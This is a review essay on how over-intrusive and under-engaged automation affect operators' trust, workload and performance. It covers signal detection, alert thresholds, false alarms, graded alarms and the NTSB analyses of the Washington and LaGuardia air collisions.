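# Over-Intrusive and Under-Engaged Automation: Effects on Operators' Trust, Workload and Performance

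## What operators supervise and how assistance can go wrong

Automation is equipment or software that does work a person would otherwise do. Pilots, drivers, air traffic controllers, power-grid operators and emergency dispatchers now spend much of their time at work setting goals for such systems, watching them run and taking over when the systems cannot handle a situation. Engineers call this supervisory control, and the operator is the person who supervises the system and is responsible for the result. Automation can fail the operator by warning, asking or intervening more than the situation warrants, or by leaving the operator uninformed and passive until something goes wrong. Researchers have studied both problems for more than forty years, mostly in conventional automation, which follows rules engineers wrote in advance, and more recently in AI systems that learn from data.

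In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Norman (1989) used the language of control theory to describe how automation changes the operator's job. Someone who controls a machine by hand compares its actual state with the desired one, corrects any difference and checks again, in a cycle called the control loop. Once a machine makes the corrections, the person manages the process instead. Operators are "out of the loop" when they have lost track of the process or the automation and are slow to step in as a result.

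### A controller and a conflict alert

In an airport tower, a controller keeps aircraft apart by radioing instructions to pilots. Software called a conflict alert compares radar tracks and warns the controller when two aircraft seem about to come too close. The European version gives up to two minutes' warning, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU's air traffic research partnership, and controllers are supposed to assess the situation at once and act. This is a light form of supervisory control. The controller still separates the aircraft, but the software helps monitor them, so the controller must also judge its warnings.

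One such tool was running at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided, killing all 67 people aboard. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, set out the analysis by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The tool's three algorithms separately check for conflicts between aircraft on straight paths, conflicts involving manoeuvres, and aircraft already close to each other. Any of them can trigger a sound, a flashing label on the radar display and an entry in a list. The warning is the same whichever algorithm triggered it, so the controller has to use other information to work out whether a collision is seconds away or the aircraft will pass harmlessly.

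*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage of a system to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the tower, radar collects the aircraft's positions with almost no human help, and the conflict algorithms do part of the analysis. The controller chooses between a turn, a climb and a warning, and transmits the instruction to the pilots, who carry it out. By contrast, an autopilot that holds an airliner level performs all four stages of its narrow task, from sensing a drift to moving the controls. A system's degree of automation is how much of a task it does across all the stages.

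*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review by a National Academies expert committee, reports criticism that schemes of this sort lack scientific grounding, assume a fixed division of labour and treat people and machines as interchangeable. It also reports the reply from the human-factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley that levels can change from moment to moment and that designers have to divide the work somehow. Kaber accepts, however, that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agree, citing a gap between the models' predictions and what happens in real installations. It is therefore safer to use the four stages to describe what the machine does than to predict what the operator will do.

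### Share of the task and involvement of the operator

The stages don't describe how often the system interrupts the operator, what it displays, or which decisions it brings to the operator's attention. Norman's examples show that a system's demands on the operator's attention can vary independently of the machine's share of the task. The two are easy to confuse because a machine that does more usually leaves the person with less to do.

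In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power from its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated for the resulting pull to the right until it could correct no further. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. The autopilot had been doing nearly all of the flying, and doing it well enough to hide the problem from the crew. Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had given the controls to the first officer instead. The captain would have handed over the same share of the task, but a first officer who had to hold more and more correction would probably have remarked on it, and the crew would have started looking for the reason several minutes earlier.

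Another of Norman's cases, the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod, involved no automation. The captain became incapacitated during the approach. Because the captain rarely acknowledged callouts, the first officer had no particular reason to be alarmed by the silence. Norman concludes that the harm comes from missing feedback, which can have causes other than automation. A few selected cases and a thought experiment cannot establish how common the problem is, but they show that a system can perform almost all of a task and still give the operator too little feedback.

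Crews may miss information even when it is available in the cockpit. Norman also describes an airliner whose autopilot masked a growing fuel imbalance by turning the control wheel. The wheel was in plain view, but nobody noticed it had turned until after the second officer queried a fuel gauge. Norman thinks more alarms would be a poor solution, because buzzers that each respond to a single threshold are a good example of how not to inform people.

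Over-intrusive automation alerts, requests input or intervenes more often or more forcefully than the situation warrants. Under-engaged automation informs or consults the operator too little or too late, regardless of how much of the task it performs. Unnecessary warnings include false alarms, where the hazard is absent, and nuisance alerts, which meet the system's criteria but are of no use to the operator at that moment. A miss is a hazard for which the system gives no warning. The balance between misses and unnecessary warnings depends partly on the alert threshold, which is the strength of evidence required to trigger a warning.

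Many conflict alerts in air traffic control are nuisance alerts. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) matched 607 conflict alerts to voice recordings from 22 US facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in en-route airspace and 44% of those near airports, and none of these cases led to an operational error. When controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert sounded 67% of the time. Many other alerts ended within moments. From these patterns, the researchers estimated that 81 to 87% were nuisance alerts. They inferred this from behaviour and timing, since nobody asked the controllers about each alert as it happened, but the recordings come from real traffic and do not depend on memory.

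The Washington tool had both faults. In the half hour before the collision, the alert could be heard in the background of 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions, and staff told investigators that it often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths or kept sounding after they had dealt with the problem. Yet it gave no indication of urgency. Wilson's (2026) NTSB presentation on the controllers' performance, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, listed desensitization as a concern.

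The alert alone does not explain the collision. The controller queried the helicopter crew about six seconds after it began, after finishing an exchange with another helicopter, and recalled noticing the conflict during a scan of the traffic. Six seconds is not slow compared with the results of a study that Homendy cites, in which expert tower controllers' average detection times for abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. The content of the controller's message was more of a problem than its timing. The controller asked whether the crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it, but procedure called for a safety alert giving the jet's position and a manoeuvre to avoid it. Investigators did conclude that cues to severity would probably speed up reactions to the most critical alerts, and the NTSB asked the FAA to add them. Allendoerfer and colleagues had recommended graded alerts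 to the FAA in 2007.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Conflict alerts leave controllers with plenty of hands-on work. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) was concerned with plants and flight decks where much less of it remains. Bainbridge argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks, which are not chosen because people are good at them, are mainly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

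Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions and little overshoot, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. After long enough as a monitor, the expert controls like the novice. Diagnosis suffers in a similar way, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they build up a working knowledge of a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has just been summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than usual from an operator whose skills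 have faded.

People struggle to stay attentive when monitoring displays on which almost nothing happens. Even an attentive operator cannot check the computer's decisions in real time if it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Only the first generation of supervisors could rely on skills they had acquired as manual operators.

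*Ironies of Automation* argues from scattered studies of process control and does not measure how fast skills decay or how much practice would preserve them. Bainbridge also allowed for exceptions. A plant should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap, and failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response because no operator could help. Frequent alarms can burden operators, but Bainbridge remarked that those who deal with them all day also get regular practice in controlling and thinking about the process.

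Bainbridge and Norman identify different problems, which call for different remedies. If the main problem is poor feedback, as Norman argues, better displays and automation that reports more of what it is doing should help considerably. Bainbridge argues that operators lose skills they no longer use, in which case even a perfectly informed operator may fly the aircraft badly. The 747 crew's situation fits both explanations, which is one reason we cannot choose between them from accident reports alone.

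The argument has since appeared in work on AI. The National Academies list it among the findings on conventional automation that may bear on human-AI teams, along with evidence that higher degrees of automation can make failures harder to recover from. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, applies it to generative AI and warns that people who hand over parts of their work may lose the skills they need to judge the results. The article reasons by analogy and acknowledges that very little is known about how such offloading affects cognitive skills.

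### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Operators can respond to poor design in different ways. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four terms: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as failures to monitor or as biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they traced commonly to false alarms, often because designers had ignored how rare the hazard was. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. Bainbridge had made the same criticism, and Parasuraman and Riley added that abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

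Over-intrusive automation often goes with disuse, and under-engaged automation with misuse. But the first two are faults of a system in its situation, while disuse and misuse describe what people do, so one does not prove the other. For example, a controller who ignores an alert about two aircraft that have already turned away from each other is using the tool sensibly. Most of the unanswered alerts in the FAA recordings may have been of this kind.

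### Measuring the effects

Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to the operator's capacity. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), developed in the 1980s. After a task, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance on scales from 0 to 100. In the full version, the operator also picks which item in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to the workload. The score is the average of the six ratings, weighted by how often the operator picked each item.

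A score of this kind gives one rating for a whole session, so it hides peaks in workload. It would not show that the Washington controller felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, found the traffic manageable after a helicopter left, and was handling 12 aircraft about 90 seconds before impact. A low score is also ambiguous, because it can come from well-designed help or from an operator who has stopped paying attention.

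Researchers generally start from Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests all three. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks, for example, where each aircraft is and which pair will conflict next, then scores the answers against the simulator's record. This can reveal when operators feel well informed but are not. Researchers cannot use SAGAT with live traffic, and it favours information that operators remember over information they could find by glancing at the display. Participants may also learn from the questions what to watch for.

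Trust is harder to measure. Questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements such as that a system is reliable or that it is deceptive. Researchers also observe behaviour, which they divide into compliance (acting on a warning) and reliance (depending on the automation, including assuming that all is well when it gives no warning). Questionnaire answers and behaviour can disagree, since an operator may distrust an alarm but obey it because the rules say so, or trust a system but override it because there is time for a second look. Behaviour also doesn't show why people acted as they did. The FAA recordings, for instance, do not show whether a controller had lost faith in the alert or had already solved the problem. Trust calibration, the match between trust and the system's actual reliability, matters most for safety. Measuring it requires knowing how reliable the system was in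 the conditions the operator faced.

Joint performance, the result that operator and automation achieve together, should be compared with what each achieves alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that controllers alone catch 90 of 100 developing conflicts in a simulator, the software alone catches 96, and the two together catch 93. The software has helped the controllers, but the pair still does worse than the software alone, perhaps because controllers dismissed correct warnings. Some combinations do worse than the operator alone. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work. Comparison with the automation alone is often impossible. A conflict alert, for example, cannot separate aircraft by itself, so there is no machine-only result for the whole job.

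Serious failures are also too rare for researchers to learn much from counting them. On the two helicopter routes near the Washington airport, radar data from January 2018 to February 2025 contain 348 encounters in which a helicopter and an airplane came within 500 feet of each other, but there were no collisions until the last weeks of that period. Researchers can stage failures in simulators, but people who volunteer for an experiment tend to expect something to go wrong.

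## How alert thresholds produce false alarms and missed warnings

A control tower alert that keeps sounding for aircraft that are moving away from each other may be badly designed, but even an accurate system mostly produces false alarms if the hazard is rare enough. Signal detection theory, which developed from research on how people perceive faint stimuli, explains why.

### Hits, misses and sensitivity

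An alerting system reduces its data to a measure of how strongly they indicate a hazard, and warns when that measure passes the alert threshold. Dangerous situations sometimes score low, and safe ones sometimes score high because of sensor error or because two aircraft head towards each other and then turn. Since the scores of safe and dangerous situations overlap, any threshold produces misses, false alarms or both. A warning about a real hazard is called a hit, and the absence of a warning in a safe situation is called a correct rejection. The hit rate, h, is the share of hazards that trigger a warning, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe situations that do.

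Sensitivity describes how well the system tells dangerous situations from safe ones. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, uses the standard index,

d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The result is the distance between the average scores of dangerous and safe situations. A system with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a d′ of about 3.3. Moving the threshold leaves d′ where it was and only exchanges misses for false alarms. To reduce both, engineers need better sensors or better algorithms.

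*Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* reports results for a machine-learning model that uses worn motion sensors to detect people getting out of bed. With the alarm set to sound at a predicted probability of 0.20, the model caught 94.1% of bed exits in public recordings and gave 4.0 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to 0.70 reduced false alarms to 0.7 an hour, but it also reduced the share of bed exits caught to 87.0%.

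### Why most warnings of a rare hazard are false

Neither h nor f tells an operator how likely a given warning is to be true. That also depends on the base rate, p, which is the probability that a hazard is present in any one situation the system checks. A hazard occurs and triggers a warning with probability hp. A safe situation occurs and triggers one with probability f(1 − p). Every warning belongs to one group or the other, so the share of true warnings is

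P(hazard | alert) = hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 100 of every 100,000 situations are hazardous, and that a system warns of 95% of the hazards but also gives false alarms in 5% of the safe situations. It would give 95 true warnings and 4,995 false ones, so only about 1.9% of its warnings would be true. If engineers cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, false alarms would fall to about 500 and the share of true warnings would rise to about 16%, but the operator would still get more than five false warnings for each true one.

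That improvement assumes the hit rate stays at 95%, which would require a better system with a d′ of 4.2 instead of 3.3. If engineers can only raise the threshold, the hit rate drops to about 76%, assuming both sets of scores follow normal curves of equal width. The system then misses about 24 of every 100 hazards instead of 5, and about 13% of its warnings are true.

Laboratory studies seldom reproduce such low base rates. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, for example, describes an experiment with an alarm whose warnings were right 90% of the time, but half the products it inspected were faulty. If one product in a thousand were faulty, less than 1% of the alarm's warnings would be right at the same setting.

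Because of nuisance alerts, the share of warnings that are useful to the operator can be well below the share that are true. The formula counts a warning as a hit if it meets the system's own definition of a hazard, even if the controller has already turned one of the aircraft away.

### Choosing the threshold by cost

Designers often choose low thresholds to make sure the system misses nothing critical, as Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, point out. Whether this is sensible depends on what each error costs. Let M be the cost of a miss and C the cost of a false alarm, and let correct outcomes cost nothing. If the evidence gives a probability q that a hazard is present, silence costs qM on average and a warning costs (1 − q)C. The warning is the cheaper choice when

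q > C / (C + M).

Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is with a hazard than without one. The system should warn when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (C / M).

The likelihood ratio required for a warning rises as hazards become rarer and falls as misses become more harmful relative to false alarms. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should warn whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 1 in 1,001. With a base rate of 0.001, the required likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, which is the example system's current threshold. That threshold therefore minimizes the total harm from errors, even though 98% of its warnings are false. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, its errors over 100,000 situations total 9,995 units, of which 5,000 come from the five misses. The higher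 threshold avoids about 4,500 false alarms but adds 19 misses, which brings the total to about 24,300 units. It would be the best choice only if a miss were about 47 times as harmful as a false alarm.

This calculation assumes that operators act on every warning. A warning helps only if the operator acts on it, and operators tend to respond more slowly or less often when few warnings are true. In the example, the low threshold gives 95 true warnings per hundred hazards and the higher one gives 76. If operators acted on every warning at the higher threshold but on fewer than 80% at the lower one, they would deal with fewer hazards at the lower threshold. The harm from a false alarm also isn't fixed, since each one may weaken the response to the next warning. Where operators respond this way, the best threshold for joint performance is higher than the formula suggests, and designers can find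 out how much higher only by studying operators.

### The Washington collision

The airliner in the January 2025 collision carried TCAS II, a conventional system that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. It gives the crew a traffic advisory when another aircraft may be a threat. If the threat grows, it normally issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off. During descent, however, TCAS II blocks resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground. In effect, the alert threshold for an instruction becomes infinitely high there, so even strong evidence of an impending collision cannot trigger one.

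Designers set this limit to prevent nuisance alerts. According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), aircraft waiting to depart had been triggering resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to filter out many of these alerts, but nobody adjusted the limit.

The crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. The announcement did not include the helicopter's position, so the pilots would have had to find it on a display while flying a demanding approach. They had also been trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The two aircraft kept converging, but TCAS gave no instruction to manoeuvre. The NTSB concluded that TCAS had operated as designed but was ineffective. The NTSB thought the crew would probably have obeyed an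 instruction, which might have prevented the collision.

Investigators then simulated the encounter with ACAS Xa, the intended successor to TCAS II, which uses probabilistic models based on machine learning. With the altitude limits unchanged, the crew would have received a traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier but still no instruction. With instructions allowed down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. The simulations covered only the circumstances of one accident, so they do not show how many unnecessary instructions the lower limit would cause on ordinary approaches. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits first and require them only if they proved safe.

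A system that better distinguishes real threats from harmless situations could reduce both false alarms and missed warnings. The NTSB cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% while giving 65% fewer alerts overall, which changing the threshold alone cannot achieve. Those results come from simulations, and no aircraft were using ACAS Xa operationally when the NTSB reported.

The conflict alert in the tower began about 26 seconds before the collision. Alert sounds can be heard in the background of 18 radio transmissions, but radar replays of the last 18 minutes contain five separate alerts, several of which lasted through more than one transmission. The NTSB's formal conclusion was about the alert's lack of severity cues, not how often it sounded. The board recommended adding those cues and training controllers to use them. An FAA manager testified that available software improvements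 could give each of the three algorithms its own colour or sound.

Better alerts would not have removed the main causes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and failed to review such routes and act on warnings about them, and that the air traffic system relied too heavily on pilots to keep apart by sight. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the river's eastern shore would have passed about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal glidepath. The board also blamed the helicopter crew's ineffective visual separation, the tower team's high workload and loss of situation awareness, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors. It listed the limitations of the aircraft's alerting systems as a contributing factor.

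The remedies remain in dispute. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the NTSB had rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 responses. The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions and speeds other aircraft broadcast. In the NTSB's simulation, such a system would have alerted the airline crew 59 seconds before the collision and announced the helicopter's direction, distance and relative height. Board member J. Todd Inman supported the technology but cautioned that many older regional aircraft cannot easily be fitted with it and that adoption would be slow.

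### The LaGuardia collision

On 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport struck a fire truck crossing the runway, and both pilots died. The airport's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, combines radar with transponder signals to warn controllers of conflicts on the runways. It missed this conflict and gave no warning.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) attributes the missing alert to ASDE-X's inability to track the vehicles reliably. The truck was one of seven vehicles that had bunched together on a taxiway on the way to an emergency, and none had a transponder. Their radar returns kept merging and separating, and the display showed two targets instead of seven. ASDE-X could not establish high-confidence tracks, so it could not compare the truck's path with the airplane's.

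The threshold that mattered here was for the quality of the data, not the nearness of the aircraft. Requiring a confident track presumably prevents stray radar returns from setting off alarms. But the system then stays silent both when it finds no conflict and when its data are too poor to determine whether there is one, and controllers who rely on its silence cannot tell which is the case. Engineers could relax the requirement and accept more false alarms, or fit transponders to the vehicles to give the system better data. AP's *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the FAA had urged airports to fit transponders.

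ASDE-X did operate another warning correctly: red lights in the taxiway that come on when an airplane approaches the runway, whether or not the system can track the vehicles waiting to cross. The lights came on 13 seconds before the controller cleared the truck to cross and stayed red until about 3 seconds before the collision. The preliminary report does not explain why the crew drove past them, although the crew had the controller's clearance.

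NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said investigators needed to do more work to tell whether a tower alert could have prevented the crash, AP reported. The controller gave the clearance at 23:37:04, the truck was moving by 23:37:07, and the controller first told it to stop at about 23:37:12, roughly 12 seconds before impact. An alert triggered by the truck's movement would have had to sound within about five seconds to warn the controller any sooner. The truck's turret operator heard the first call to stop but did not realise who it was for.

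Staffing is also under scrutiny. One controller was transmitting on both the tower and ground frequencies while the other coordinated the emergency. The FAA later found that two controllers had left work an hour early that night, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *2 air traffic controllers left early* (2026). The preliminary report does not give a probable cause.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, has more than one threshold. For instance, strong evidence triggers a red alarm and weaker evidence triggers a yellow warning. Designers hope to keep the high hit rate of a low threshold while showing operators which alerts are probably true.

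Wiczorek and colleagues tested the idea with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm checked 100 containers, about 30 of which were faulty. The alarm had two, three or four stages, depending on the group. The students had to decide whether to repair each container the alarm flagged, without inspecting it themselves. Every version of the alarm had the same sensitivity and flagged 68 containers.

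| Alarm | Share of alerts that were true | Alerts acted on, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage, red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three-stage, yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage, red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Four-stage, amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Four-stage, yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students with graded alarms made fewer unnecessary repairs than those with a two-state alarm, but they did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers. Judging from the response counts, students repaired roughly 16 of the 30 faulty containers with the two-state alarm, 18 with three stages and 20 with four. Most of the gain therefore came from ignoring false warnings.

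The payment scheme may explain part of this. The students lost two points for each missed fault and each unnecessary repair, so they should have acted only on alerts that were more likely than not to be true. Under those terms, they were right to ignore yellow warnings. In a control tower, where a miss can do far more harm than a second look, ignoring a 29% chance of a collision would be a serious mistake.

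The extra stages may not have been necessary either. Students with the four-stage alarm ignored nearly all the yellow warnings, so they may have treated yellow as green. Wiczorek and colleagues acknowledge that, if so, a two-state alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

Graded alerts can also worsen performance. In Zhou's simulated subway checkpoint, 18 graduate students searched X-ray images of baggage with advice from an automated aid. The graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" to the plain "Danger" and "Safe" messages. When the aid was right 90% of the time, students averaged a d′ of 1.87 with graded messages, lower than they achieved with plain messages and lower than the 2.56 the aid achieved alone. Results with the two formats did not differ significantly when the aid was right 70% or 80% of the time. With only six students at each level of reliability,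 the study is weak evidence about where grading starts to hurt performance, but it suggests that extra messages can make accurate advice less useful.

Graded alarms do not reliably reduce the harm interruptions do to performance. In an earlier experiment with the chemical-plant task, a three-stage alarm improved performance on the students' other work, but the 2014 study found no such benefit. In Colcombe's four experiments with cockpit traffic alerts, more false alarms led to poorer tracking and working memory, and likelihood alerts did not offset the harm from a low threshold.

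Unlike these designs, the NTSB's proposal for the tower would grade alerts by the severity of the conflict. A likelihood alarm could give the same colour to a probable conflict two minutes away and to one only seconds away, but the Washington controller needed to know which it was.

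## How false alarms and frequent interruptions change operators' responses

Operators who stop acting on an alarm's warnings may still trust its silence. In papers published in 2001 and 2004, the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on warnings, from reliance, which is trusting silence, and suggested that different errors damage them. False alarms should reduce compliance, so that operators respond slowly to warnings or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Misses should reduce reliance, so that operators keep checking the raw data and neglect their other work. If compliance and reliance are fully independent, operators whose alarm never misses a hazard can do other things while it is quiet, however many false alarms it gives.

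### Testing the distinction

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students with a simulated conventional alarm. The students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that were right in only 60% of trials. The false-alarm-prone version caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The miss-prone version gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Students knew which kind of error to expect.

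| Measure | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to report it after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Sensitivity (d′) of the student's final answers | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

As Meyer's account predicts, misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students reacted as fast as those with a perfect alarm. Students with the false-alarm-prone version took about four times as long but eventually agreed with 93% of its correct alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge first. They also accepted 35% of its false alarms, and they were slower and less accurate than students with no alarm.

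The results for reliance did not fully match the prediction. Dixon and colleagues measured how well students tracked the target in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. Average tracking error was 182 with the miss-prone alarm and 243 with the false-alarm-prone one, compared with 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The difference between the two faulty alarms was not statistically significant, but students with the false-alarm-prone alarm tracked significantly worse than those with a perfect alarm, even though silence from either of these alarms always meant that nothing had failed. The researchers concluded that false alarms had damaged reliance as well as compliance.

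Students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare rather than out of distrust. The false-alarm-prone version sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so they could be almost certain that they would have to judge the gauge within a few seconds. Dixon and colleagues mention this possibility and two others: that the sound itself was distracting, and that people notice false alarms more than misses and so lose faith in the whole system.

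Later experiments found less harm from false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while a conventional alert watched for conflicting traffic. The alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms per condition in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the next. Compliance fell, but tracking improved, presumably because pilots felt less need to watch the traffic display. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* describes a baggage-screening experiment in which the aid was right 95% of the time and false alarms did no more harm than misses. The argument that false alarms are more harmful than misses therefore relies on alarms that were wrong far more often than this aid. An alarm that sounds falsely in 80% of safe trials may be too unreliable to generalise from.

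### The 70% break-even figure

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable a diagnostic aid must be to help its users. They pooled 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored most comparisons +1 if the aid helped significantly, −1 if it hurt and 0 if it made no clear difference. Then they fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, the share of all its judgements, both alarms and silences, that were right. The line crossed zero, where the aid neither helped nor hurt, at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

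Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis for the FAA. They excluded studies without a comparable unaided condition, added three that the first analysis had left out, and replaced the scores with effect sizes, which express the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies they obtained

effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

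which is zero at a reliability of 65%. That sounds like confirmation, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. All the clearly negative results came from two studies by one research group using similar simulated flight tasks, and the students' gauge experiment was one of them. Without those two studies the data contain no break-even point. Three other studies in the 2007 synthesis had also found that aids could do harm, but Rein and colleagues excluded them for lack of a direct comparison with unaided work.

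More basically, reliability includes the times a system is correctly silent, which are plentiful when hazards are rare. The hypothetical system in the previous section, with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, is right 95% of the time, well above the 70% mark, even though 98% of its warnings are false. Rein and colleagues met the same problem with the FAA's Conflict Probe, conventional software that looks for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Its reliability was above their whole confidence interval if they gave it credit for staying silent about aircraft that passed within 25 or 30 nautical miles of each other without a conflict, and below the interval if they gave no credit for silence. Measuring the share of alerts that are true would avoid this problem, but across the 12 studies that share did not reliably predict whether an aid helped.

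*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled 22 studies of people doing two tasks at once to ask how good an aid has to be before people follow it without checking. As the share of true alarms rose, people followed more alarms unchecked and checked fewer, and the two trend lines crossed where about 70% of alarms were true. For silences, they crossed near 60%. The first figure is close to Wickens and Dixon's, as Schuler notes, but this may be a coincidence, because their figure is a percentage of all judgements and concerns performance, while Schuler's is a percentage of alarms and concerns habits. The trend in checking rests on only three studies for alarms and two for silences.

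Whether people are right to stop checking at 70% depends on what errors and checks cost. Schuler presents a rule, proposed by Yang, that becomes short in the notation of the previous section, where M is the cost of a miss and C the cost of a false alarm that the operator acts on. Let v be the share of alarms that are true, and let a check cost k and always reveal the truth. Acting on an alarm unchecked then costs (1 − v)C on average, ignoring it costs vM, and checking it costs k. Checking is the cheapest choice when

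k/M < v < 1 − k/C.

If any error is four times as bad as having to check an alarm, people should ignore alarms that are true less than 25% of the time, check those that are true 25% to 75% of the time, and act immediately on those that are true more often. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as having to check, even an alarm that is true twice in a thousand times is worth checking. The right thresholds therefore differ between a student earning points and a controller separating aircraft.

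People also get less out of good aids than they could. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's ability to tell signals from noise but the 60% aid did not, which is compatible with a break-even point between 60% and 85%. But earlier studies had found that aided performance fell well short of the best possible. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports the same shortfall with an aid whose d′ was 3 and which stated how certain it was each time. People combined its judgements with their own almost as inefficiently as the worst strategies the research considered, while pairs of people made much better use of each other's judgements. One proposed explanation, which *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022)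 examines, is that people lean towards the aid's answer, but not far enough.

### False alerts in working control rooms

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined whether frequent false alerts slow controllers' responses to true ones, as they had with the students. They used radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities, and 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with higher false-alert rates did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert began, as they had in the voice recordings that Allendoerfer and colleagues studied. A comparison of five facilities could easily miss a small effect, but it should have shown one as large as that in the gauge experiment.

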